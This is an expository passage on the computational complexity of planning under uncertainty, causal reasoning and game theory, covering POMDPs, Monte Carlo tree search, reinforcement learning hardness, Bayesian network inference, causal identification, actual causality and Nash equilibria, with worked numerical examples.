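Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra made the tiger problem the standard example in 1998. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time.

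At first the agent gives each side a probability of 50%. If it hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the right-hand door would then earn about 6.7 points on average. If the second growl comes from the right, the probability returns to 50%.

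### Why the whole history can matter

In the tiger problem, the agent should open a door after two growls on the left but listen again after one on each side, even if the latest growl came from the left both times. It only has to remember how many more growls came from one side than from the other. Other problems have no such shortcut, and a policy may have to specify an action separately for each possible history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20.

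Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy for a POMDP achieves a given average reward over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This holds even when the input lists every state, so hidden information alone takes the problem from P to PSPACE. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011; first appeared in 2001) shows why with a construction that resembles a quiz about the dinner party.

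1. A quizmaster goes through the guests in order. The agent decides whether to invite the first, a coin decides about the second, and so on alternately. The agent sees how each coin lands.
2. The quizmaster then goes through the host's conditions and asks the agent again about the guests in them. The agent wins if its answers meet every condition.

The agent could cheat by changing its answers in step 2. A quizmaster who remembered every answer would catch this, but an environment that did so for 300 guests would need at least 2³⁰⁰ states. So the quizmaster secretly picks one guest beforehand and tracks only that guest, which takes roughly two million states for 300 guests and 1,000 conditions. The agent doesn't know which guest was picked, so any changed answer may lose it the prize, and over enough rounds cheating is no longer worthwhile. An honest agent's decision about guest 299 can depend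 on all 149 earlier coin flips, which have 2¹⁴⁹ possible outcomes.

The problem is still in PSPACE because a program can search the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, as with Go.

### No limit on the number of steps

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The limit of 2ⁿ steps for classical plans doesn't apply to a POMDP, because the agent's situation is its belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The agent may never hold the same belief twice, so a search can't safely stop at any plan length.

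The problem is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing and whose plan is a list of actions. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) explains a proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton that turns the halting problem into a problem of this type. The agent's actions spell out, symbol by symbol, a record of a program running until it stops, and the environment has to check this record. This requires comparing numbers that can grow without limit. An environment with a fixed number of states can't count that far, so the check uses coin tosses instead.

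Suppose the record contains a block of 10 a's followed by a block of 22 b's, and the two blocks should be equally long. The environment tosses a red coin twice for each a, an orange coin twice for each b, and a blue and a green coin once for every letter. If the blocks were equally long, all four coins would get the same number of tosses, and each would be equally likely to land heads every time. Here red gets only 20 tosses, while blue and green get 32 each. The chance of red landing heads every time is about one in a million, but for blue or green it is less than one in two billion. An unbroken run of heads is therefore at least 2,000 times as likely to come from red or orange as from blue or green, and when one finally occurs, it is strong evidence about whether the blocks match. (The environment detects small differences separately, by counting up to 11 and starting again from 0.)

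The agent repeats the record until enough of these rare events have occurred. If the program stops, some list of actions succeeds with a probability above 99%, but no list has more than a 1% chance if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can estimate the best plan's chance of success in every case, even roughly. The plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a record of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps.

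Planning can be undecidable even in a tiny environment. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) describes an environment with seven states and a small, fixed set of actions. No algorithm can decide, for every set of starting probabilities, whether some list of actions ends in the target state with a probability above 1/7.

Some related questions do have algorithms. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 100 steps away count for less than 0.003% of their full value, so a program can ignore them and still estimate the best total closely. Only the exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), deciding whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their exact probabilities, and n states have only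 2ⁿ subsets.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, found a large class of problems in which an algorithm can approximate the best chance of success as closely as desired. In this class, which includes the tiger problem, an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation, so it never loses track of the state afterwards. However, the upper bound on the algorithm's running time is triply exponential (an exponential of an exponential of an exponential).

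### Are good approximations easier?

Lusena and colleagues showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a policy close to the best one unless some complexity classes turn out to be equal. This holds even when the number of steps is limited.

A simpler version of the quiz shows how the argument works. The quizmaster secretly picks one of the host's ten conditions at random, and the agent says "invite" or "leave out" for each guest without getting any feedback. It wins if its answers satisfy the chosen condition. If some guest list meets all ten conditions, an agent that uses it always wins. Otherwise every list breaks at least one condition, so the agent wins at most 90% of the time. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the agent gets a prize only if it wins them all. Its best chance of getting the prize is 100% if such a list exists and less than 0.003% if not. A fast algorithm that always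 achieved at least half the best possible chance could distinguish these cases and therefore solve 3-SAT.

For agents without memory, Lusena and colleagues proved that even finding a policy that does better than the average policy is impossible in polynomial time unless P equals NP. For agents with full memory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the best result to within a constant factor unless P equals PSPACE. Fast methods may still do well on many particular POMDPs, they stress, though nobody can guarantee this for all of them. Lusena and colleagues also cite a 1996 result by Dima Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko, which shows that more informative observations help agents that want to reach a goal. If every observation narrows the possibilities to a fixed number of states, a fast algorithm can get within a fixed margin of the best chance of success.

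### Several agents with different information

Two rescue robots searching different floors of a building may share a goal but have no radio contact. A decentralised POMDP describes such a team, in which all agents receive the same reward but each must act only on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives a proof, dating from 2000, that finding the best policies over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents.

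The proof starts from the problem of tiling a square floor about a billion tiles wide. A series of 120 coin tosses chooses two positions on the floor. One agent sees only the first position, the other sees only the second, and each names a tile pattern for the position it sees. They lose a point if they name different patterns for the same position, if they name patterns that may not lie side by side for neighbouring positions, or if the corner tile is wrong. Neither agent knows what the other saw, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same complete and correct plan of the floor. A perfect pair of policies therefore exists exactly when the floor can be tiled.

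If the agents could talk, they could pool their observations and act as one agent with a single belief. A program could then work out the best action after each history separately. Without communication, one robot's best action depends on what the other would do after every history it might have had, so the program has to choose whole policies together. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, each robot has 1,023 possible histories to prepare for, and the number of pairs of policies has 616 digits. Bernstein and colleagues also proved that with three agents the problem is still NEXP-complete when their combined observations reveal the state completely.

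### Replanning over a short horizon

The simplest way to handle uncertainty is to plan as if there were none, take one step, look at what happened and plan again. FF-Replan, a program that treated random actions as predictable and called a classical planner whenever something unexpected happened, won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. This approach works well when mistakes are easy to correct. But a planner that considers only the most likely result of each action will take a shortcut along a cliff even if the chance of falling is 40%.

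An agent that treats its most likely state as certain also sees no reason to gather information. In the tiger problem, it would open a door after the first growl and lose 6.5 points on average. Looking only a few steps ahead can also lead to poor decisions. If the workshop owner plans just two days ahead each morning, running the worn machine always looks better than repairing it (9.50 against 9.00), so the owner never repairs it and ends up with a discounted total of 50 instead of 62.

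### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good actions are by simulating what might happen after them. It builds a tree of the states and actions it has tried, starting from the present state, and in each simulation it goes down this tree by choosing the action with the largest score:

Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The square root is large for actions with few trials, and the constant c sets the weight of this term. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced this rule in 2006. When the search reaches an action it hasn't tried, it adds the action to the tree, plays on with random or rule-of-thumb moves, and updates the averages along the path.

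Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and c is 1. It has tried action A 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.5.

- A scores 0.6 + √(4.605 / 80) = 0.84.
- B scores 0.5 + √(4.605 / 20) = 0.98.

The search tries B, although A has the better average. If the simulation fails and returns 0, B's average falls to 0.476 and its score to 0.94, so the search picks B again. It would switch back to A only after five failures in a row.

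When the state is hidden, each simulation starts from a state drawn at random according to the agent's beliefs, so the search never has to list every state. Its averages approach the true values if it runs long enough, but that can take extremely long. If only one exact sequence of 30 two-way choices leads to a large reward, a random simulation has less than one chance in a billion of finding it, and until one does, the averages lead the search to favor other choices. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that on some misleading trees, the time needed grows far faster than exponentially with depth.

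### Point-based value iteration

Value iteration also works on beliefs. For a fixed plan, the average reward is a straight-line function of the belief. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100. The best value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. One step of planning in the tiger problem gives three lines, one per action. Two steps can give 27, three steps 2,187 and four steps 14,348,907, because each longer plan combines a first action with a follow-up plan for each of the two sounds. An exact method can discard lines that are never the highest, but in the worst case the number left still grows exponentially.

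Point-based value iteration, which Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published in 2003, keeps only the best line at each of a limited set of beliefs, so 100 beliefs give at most 100 lines. The result is accurate if every belief the agent might reach is close to one in the set, but ensuring this takes many more beliefs as the number of states grows. Covering all beliefs in steps of ten percentage points takes 11 points for two states, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. Practical programs therefore mostly use beliefs that come up in simulations, and they may do badly in situations the simulations missed.

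### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns from experience how good actions are, without starting from a table of probabilities. Q-learning, a basic method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the workshop owner's estimate for repairing a worn machine is 40 and the estimate for running a good one is 50, a repair gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 40 to 40.5.

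A robot with a billion states can't visit each of them, so it has to generalise by learning a function, often a neural network, that computes estimates from features of the state. This makes very large problems manageable, but the estimates may be wrong in states unlike those in its training.

Learning can be intractable even when a very simple function gives the true values exactly. Suppose these values are a weighted sum of known features, and the agent only has to find the weights. In ordinary statistics this is linear regression, which is easy. In reinforcement learning, however, the target for each estimate includes the highest of several later estimates, which depend on the same unknown weights. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the first proof that, in this setting, a polynomial number of trials can be enough to determine a good policy even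 though no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP equals RP. That equality would mean that fast randomized algorithms can solve 3-SAT.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened this result to a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the number of steps. The proof assumes that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 contradict that assumption, so the exponential bound no longer follows, but the earlier result based on NP and RP still stands.

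## Why is causal reasoning hard, and which parts of it are easy?

An agent in a Markov decision process starts out knowing the probability of each result of its actions. In practice, agents often have to use causal reasoning to estimate these probabilities themselves, sometimes from records of what people did for their own reasons.

### Three questions about one drug

Suppose a hospital has records of many patients with the same infection. Half of the cases were severe. Doctors gave a certain drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these recovery rates:

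| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |

A Bayesian network describes such a situation with a graph and a set of tables. The graph has a point for each variable and arrows between some of them, which must never form a loop. Here the arrows run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery and from drug to recovery. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and the table for X gives its probabilities for every combination of their values. The probability of a complete case is a product with one entry from each table:

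P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For example, the probability that a patient has a severe case, gets the drug and recovers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, this description needs at most 240 numbers, instead of one for each of their 2³⁰ combinations.

A visitor who sees that a patient got the drug should expect a 58% chance of recovery. Of the patients who got it, 80% had a severe case, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The rate for patients who did not get it is 70%, so the drug looks harmful.

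If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, severity would no longer influence who gets it, so we remove the arrow from severity to drug. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes such an intervention as do(drug). Half of the treated patients would have severe cases, so 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover. If nobody got the drug, 55% would recover, so it actually helps. A Bayesian network gives the right answer here only if its arrows stand for causes. Moving a barometer's needle won't bring rain, even though a falling barometer helps us predict the weather, as *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) points out.

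Finally, would a patient with a severe case who went without the drug and didn't recover have recovered with it? Such a question about what would have happened otherwise is called a counterfactual, and the tables can't answer it. It takes a structural causal model, in which hidden factors supply all the randomness and a function fixes every other variable once its causes are known. Suppose each patient has a hidden score from 1 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Here are two possible models for severe cases:

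- Patients recover without the drug if their score is at most 30, and with the drug if it is at most 50. Our patient's score must be between 31 and 100, and the drug would have helped at 20 of these 70 scores, or 29%.
- Patients recover without the drug if their score is at most 30, and with the drug if it is above 50. The drug would have helped at 50 of the 70 scores, or 71%.

Both models fit every number in the hospital's table. Even a randomized trial of the drug couldn't distinguish them, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

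### Why computing a probability is hard

Computing a probability in a network is called inference. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. The dinner party shows how a network can encode 3-SAT:

1. Make a variable for each guest, with no parents and a 50% chance of coming.
2. Make a variable for each of the host's conditions, with arrows from the three guests it mentions. Its table contains only zeros and ones, and makes it true exactly when the condition holds.
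3. Join the conditions in a chain of "and" variables, each with two parents. The last one is true only if all the conditions hold.

With 300 guests and 1,000 conditions, this takes 2,299 variables, each with at most three parents. The last variable has a probability above zero exactly when some guest list meets all the conditions.

For the three-guest party, the exact probability is 5/8 because five of the eight possible lists work. Multiplying the probability by the number of possible lists always gives the number of suitable ones, so exact inference is as hard as any problem in #P. Roth (1993) studied this link with counting in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* and found that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formulas he considered.

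An approximation with a guaranteed relative error, such as one within a factor of two of the true probability, must be zero when that probability is zero and positive otherwise. Computing such an approximation in the dinner network is therefore enough to solve 3-SAT.

If the agent hasn't observed anything, it is easy to estimate an event's probability to within a fixed absolute error, such as two percentage points. A program can simulate the network 10,000 times, drawing each variable after its parents, and count how often the event occurs. The share of runs in which it occurs will almost certainly be within two points of the true probability.

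Observations make this hard too. Suppose the agent learns that all the conditions hold and asks how likely it is that Ann came, and that some fast program can always estimate such probabilities to within 49 percentage points. If the estimate is at least 50%, the true probability is above zero, so some suitable list includes Ann. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 100%, so some suitable list leaves her out. The host can settle Ann's invitation accordingly, add it to the observations, ask about Ben, and so on. After 300 estimates, the host has a complete list that meets all the conditions, if one exists. Dagum and Luby (1994) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that no polynomial-time program can give either kind of guarantee unless P equals NP or, for randomized programs, NP equals RP.

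These proofs rely on probabilities at or very near zero. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, gave a fast randomized method for networks without such extremes, when the agent has observed only a few variables. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that in these networks, changing the values of a variable's parents can multiply the probability of any of that variable's values by only a limited factor. The dinner network doesn't meet this requirement because a guest's decision can change the probability of a condition from 0 to 1.

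### Variable elimination and treewidth

Variable elimination is an exact method that removes variables from the calculation one at a time by summing over their possible values. The order of removal greatly affects how large the calculation gets. Suppose a disease has arrows to 30 symptoms. A program that eliminates the symptoms first needs only small tables, each linking one symptom to the disease. If it eliminates the disease first, it needs a table covering every combination of the 30 symptoms, which has more than a billion entries.

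Treewidth measures how large these tables must get. It is defined on the graph you get by joining every two variables that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each time you eliminate a variable, you join all its remaining neighbors to one another. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbors any variable has when you eliminate it, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any order. For n yes-or-no variables, the method takes time roughly proportional to n × 2ʷ.

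The disease network is a tree, so its treewidth is 1 and inference takes time proportional to its size. A square grid with k variables on each side has a treewidth of k. At k = 20 the largest table has about two million entries, but at k = 60 it has more than two quintillion. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so programs use a rule of thumb, such as eliminating the variable that requires the fewest new links at each step.

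Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, showed that low treewidth is the only property of a network's graph that can guarantee fast inference. They assumed a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP and a hypothesis about grids inside graphs, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. Inference in a particular network with high treewidth may still be easy because of the numbers in its tables. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) found that the treewidth of random networks stops being bounded while they are still sparse, so even networks with few arrows can be difficult.

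Counterfactuals involve two worlds, and a program can answer them with a twin network, which contains a second copy of every variable except the hidden factors, because these are the same in both worlds. To work out whether the hospital's patient would have recovered with the drug, the program enters "no drug, no recovery" in the first copy, sets the drug to "yes" in the second, and computes the probability of recovery there. Han and colleagues proved that if the original network has treewidth w, the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1. If the largest table for the original network has 2,048 entries, the largest one for the twin needs at most about four million. So when the whole structural causal model is known, counterfactuals are tractable whenever the other two kinds of question are. The difficulty is usually in knowing the model, as the two scoring rules for patients showed.

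### Sampling and belief propagation

When the treewidth is too high, variable elimination runs out of memory, so the user at least knows that it has failed. Faster methods can return a wrong answer without warning.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most common kind of sampling, starts from one complete case and repeatedly redraws one variable given the current values of the others. The share of time it spends in each case eventually approaches that case's probability, but this can take a very large number of redraws. Suppose two lamps are equally likely to be both on or both off, and differ in only one case in a million. If the program starts with both lamps on, each redraw has about a one-in-a-million chance of switching a lamp off. After 10,000 redraws, it will most likely report that the lamps are always on. Because the samples all agree, the user has no reason to suspect that the true probability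 is 50%. The slides *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* observe that such methods favor scale over guarantees. Small errors are often harmless, but mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.96 usually causes problems.

In belief propagation, every variable repeatedly sends each neighbor a summary of the evidence received from its other neighbors. On a tree, this gives exact probabilities after one pass in each direction. On a graph with loops, evidence can travel around a loop back to its source and be counted again.

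For example, three yes-or-no variables might form a ring in which each link makes agreement nine times as likely as disagreement. Evidence about the first variable favors "yes" by four to one. The links are symmetric between "yes" and "no", so the exact probability that the first variable is "yes" is 80%. Belief propagation converges to about 96% because it counts the same evidence several times. Nothing looks wrong when it converges like this, whereas on other graphs the messages never converge, which is easy to notice.

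### Finding an effect without an experiment

The hospital could calculate the effect of giving everyone the drug because it had recorded severity. Without that record, it would have to determine whether any calculation on the remaining data is guaranteed to give the right answer. This is called the identification problem, and it is one of the easy parts of causal reasoning if the graph is known, including the arrows to and from hidden variables.

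Suppose severity is missing from the records, but they show who got a prescription and who took the drug. Severity influences prescriptions and recovery, as before. Of the patients with a prescription, 90% took the drug, and 10% of the others got it elsewhere, regardless of severity. Half of the patients had a prescription, and their recovery rates were:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
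| Prescription | 58% | 40% |
| No prescription | 82% | 70% |

Overall, 56.2% of patients with a prescription recovered, compared with 71.2% of those without one. Pearl's front-door formula corrects for the missing variable. With x for the prescription, z for taking the drug and y for recovery, it is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The inner sum averages each column of the table over patients with and without a prescription, which gives 70% for taking the drug and 55% for not taking it. These are the same effects as before, even though nobody recorded severity. The outer sum then gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 55% = 68.5% if everyone gets a prescription, and 56.5% if nobody does.

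In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published an algorithm that takes any graph of this kind and either returns a formula for the effect or shows that none exists. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012), the algorithm ends after a number of recursive calls that is polynomial in the size of the graph. Shpitser and Pearl also solved the problem for effects within a subgroup, such as patients over 60, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012).

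Computing the formula's value can still be hard. A formula that adjusts for 30 yes-or-no background variables fits on one line, but it sums over more than a billion combinations of their values, most of which may never occur in the data. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) gives an efficient method for some cases where the intervention sets only a limited number of variables.

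The algorithm also can't check whether the graph is correct. If severely ill patients were more likely to take what their doctor prescribed, the graph would be missing an arrow, and the front-door formula would give a wrong number without any indication of the error.

### Learning the graph from data

If the graph is unknown, a program can try to learn it by scoring every possible graph for fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity. There are 25 possible graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. At a billion graphs a second, scoring all the ten-variable graphs would take about 130 years.

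David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the best-scoring network is NP-hard, even if each variable has at most two parents. His proof used an artificial scoring rule and a single data record, so it left open whether the problem gets easier with plenty of data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) showed that the problem is still NP-hard with plenty of data, even when the learner knows the true probabilities exactly and can get any inference question answered instantly.

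The proof starts from a map of one-way streets, where the task is to close as few streets as possible so that nobody can drive in a circle. Each street becomes a small group of variables that the learner can connect in two ways. The first way creates a path of arrows in the direction of the street, and the second avoids this but needs two more numbers in the network's tables. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so the learner has to use the second way for at least one street in every circle. Finding the simplest network therefore means finding the smallest set of streets to close.

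Some special cases of learning a network from data are easy. A method that C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu published in 1968 finds the best tree in polynomial time. But finding the best path, in which the variables form a single line, is NP-hard. Finding the best network of any fixed treewidth above 1 is also NP-hard, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014). Learning is also fast if some graph matches all the dependences in the data exactly and each variable has only a few parents, but Chickering and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold in most real situations.

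Even the best score may not determine which way the arrows point. In the hospital's graph, an arrow connects every pair of variables. All six graphs of this kind, including one in which recovery causes severity, fit the records equally well and need the same number of table entries. Choosing among them requires an experiment or outside knowledge.

Greedy search starts with a simple graph and repeatedly makes the single change that improves the score most. It stops when no single change helps, so it may end far from the best graph. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a lamp lights up when they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so adding a single arrow doesn't improve the fit. A greedy search that starts without arrows will therefore stop immediately and return a graph with no arrows, although any two variables determine the third.

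Continuous search replaces the choice of arrows with a table W of adjustable weights, where a weight of zero means no arrow. Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, NOTEARS, in 2018. It uses the fact that a graph on n variables has no loops exactly when

trace(exp(W∘W)) − n = 0

Here W∘W is the table with every weight squared. The diagonals of its powers add up the strengths of all loops of each length, so the expression is zero only if the graph has no loops. A program can then improve the weights gradually, as in training a neural network, but it can also get stuck at a poor solution. Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed in 2021 that such methods had done well on simulated data partly because variables further down the graph tended to vary more. Changing a variable's units can therefore change which way the arrows point, again without warning.

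### Deciding what caused an event

Sometimes the model is known and the question is which event actually caused an outcome. Courts often ask whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard case where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it was clearly the cause.

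Halpern's solution is to keep some facts as they actually were while imagining the change. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we imagine instead that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks whichever facts we hold fixed, so his throw wasn't a cause.

A program can easily check a proposed set of facts by running the model's equations again, but finding the right set among exponentially many is hard. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under this definition. The problem is somewhat harder if the cause may consist of several events together, because a program must also check that none of them is superfluous.

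Two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl, from 2001 and 2005, also allow imagined facts, such as Billy not throwing. To exclude false causes, they require the outcome to survive a range of further changes. Roughly, a program has to find one choice that works for all of those changes, which places the general problem one level above NP. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 that the problem is at this level under the 2001 definition, but only NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) showed that under the 2005 definition the problem is above NP even with yes-or-no variables.

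The 2005 definition was a response to cases like the following. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it lets us imagine that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 definition is stricter and avoids this mistake, but it takes more work to check.

Restricting the model can make causes easier to check. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures bring down a system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that a program can check causes in these trees in polynomial time under Halpern's 2015 definition. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the problem is NP-complete. That is easier than in yes-or-no models generally for the 2005 definition, but no easier for the 2001 definition. For more general models, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality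 with SAT Solving* (2019) uses a SAT solver to search for a suitable set of facts.

### Checking whether causal claims are consistent

An agent may also have a list of claims from different sources and no model. In the hospital's records, half of the patients got the drug and 42% of those didn't recover, which is 21% of all patients. A claim that 85% would recover if everyone got the drug can't be true, because that 21% got the drug and still didn't recover, so at most 79% could.

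The general problem is to decide whether any structural causal model satisfies all the claims. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) proves that this is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, whether or not the claims involve interventions. The agent has to find the model as well as reason about it, and a model of n yes-or-no variables can involve 2ⁿ unknown probabilities. If the claims multiply probabilities, the problem becomes a huge system of polynomial equations in those unknowns.

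If the claims only add probabilities, the three kinds of question differ in difficulty. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, found that:

- for claims about what the agent would see, a model with only a few possible cases is enough, and the remaining difficulty is in counting;
- for claims about interventions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the model must respond correctly to every setting of some variables, much as a Go player must have an answer to every move;
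- for counterfactual claims, it is NEXP-complete, because they compare the results of different interventions, so a program can't check these one at a time and forget them.

These results depend on how the claims are written. The symbol Σ lets a single line add up a billion probabilities that the agent would otherwise have to write out one by one. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) shows that if claims can't use Σ and only add probabilities, checking them is NP-complete, with or without interventions.

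## Why is it hard to reason about what other agents will do?

Another agent may base its action on what it expects a robot to do, and the robot's best action then depends on that agent's choice. The robot's gripper, by contrast, slips half the time whatever the robot expects. Game theory studies situations in which agents' choices depend on each other in this way. Each player in a game has its own payoffs, unlike the rescue robots described earlier, which shared a single reward.

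### A small game

A driver parks every day in a lot where a ticket costs $4. The company that runs the lot pays $3 to send an inspector and collects $20 from a driver caught without a ticket. Each side decides without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the driver's payoff first and the company's second, in dollars.

| | Company checks | Company doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Driver buys a ticket | −4, 1 | −4, 4 |
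| Driver doesn't buy one | −20, 17 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the driver always buys a ticket, the company saves money by not checking. The driver then stops buying tickets, so the company starts checking, and the driver goes back to buying them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here, that requires both sides to choose at random, which is called a mixed strategy.

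Let q be the probability that the company checks. A ticket costs the driver $4, and going without one costs $20q on average. If either option were cheaper, the driver would always take it, so in equilibrium 20q = 4 and the company checks 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that the driver doesn't buy a ticket. Checking earns the company 1(1 − p) + 17p, and not checking earns it 4(1 − p). These are equal when the driver goes without a ticket 15% of the time.

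Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. If an inspector cost $6 instead of $3, the company would still check 20% of the time, but the driver would go without a ticket 30% of the time.

In larger games, the equations are still easy to solve once we know each player's support, which is the set of actions the player uses with nonzero probability. Finding the right supports is hard. A player with 20 actions has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible supports, so a naive search for two such players may have to try about 10¹² pairs. With 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁰ pairs.

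### Equilibria at the end of a path

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Because an equilibrium always exists, finding one is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, a reduction could turn every dinner problem into a game whose equilibria show whether a suitable guest list exists. When there was no such list, an equilibrium would be a short proof of that, and few theorists believe that such proofs always exist.

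The class that fits is PPAD, which an earlier section compared to looking for a dead end in a building of one-way doors. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gives the formal version, called End of a Line. Every room has a number with m binary digits. One circuit, S, computes which room comes after x, and another, P, computes which room comes before it. A door leads from x to y only if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Room 0 has a door out but no door in, and the task is to find a room x such that

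P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0

In other words, room x has no door out, or it has no door in and isn't the starting room. With 50 binary digits there are about 10¹⁵ rooms, but the two circuits may fit on a page.

For two-player games, the path comes from an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response to the other player's strategy. The algorithm exempts one action from this requirement and moves between corner points where all other actions still meet it. Each of these points has at most two neighbors, so they form paths. One path starts at an artificial point where neither player uses any action and ends at an equilibrium. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2004 that in some games this path is exponentially long, whichever action the algorithm exempts.

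### Why two players are enough

Proving that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete also requires translating End of a Line into a game. The translation uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous function from a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, a point that the function doesn't move. Researchers draw the path of rooms as a thin tube inside a cube with many dimensions. They then define a function whose only fixed points are near the path's unknown ends, so finding a fixed point means finding an end.

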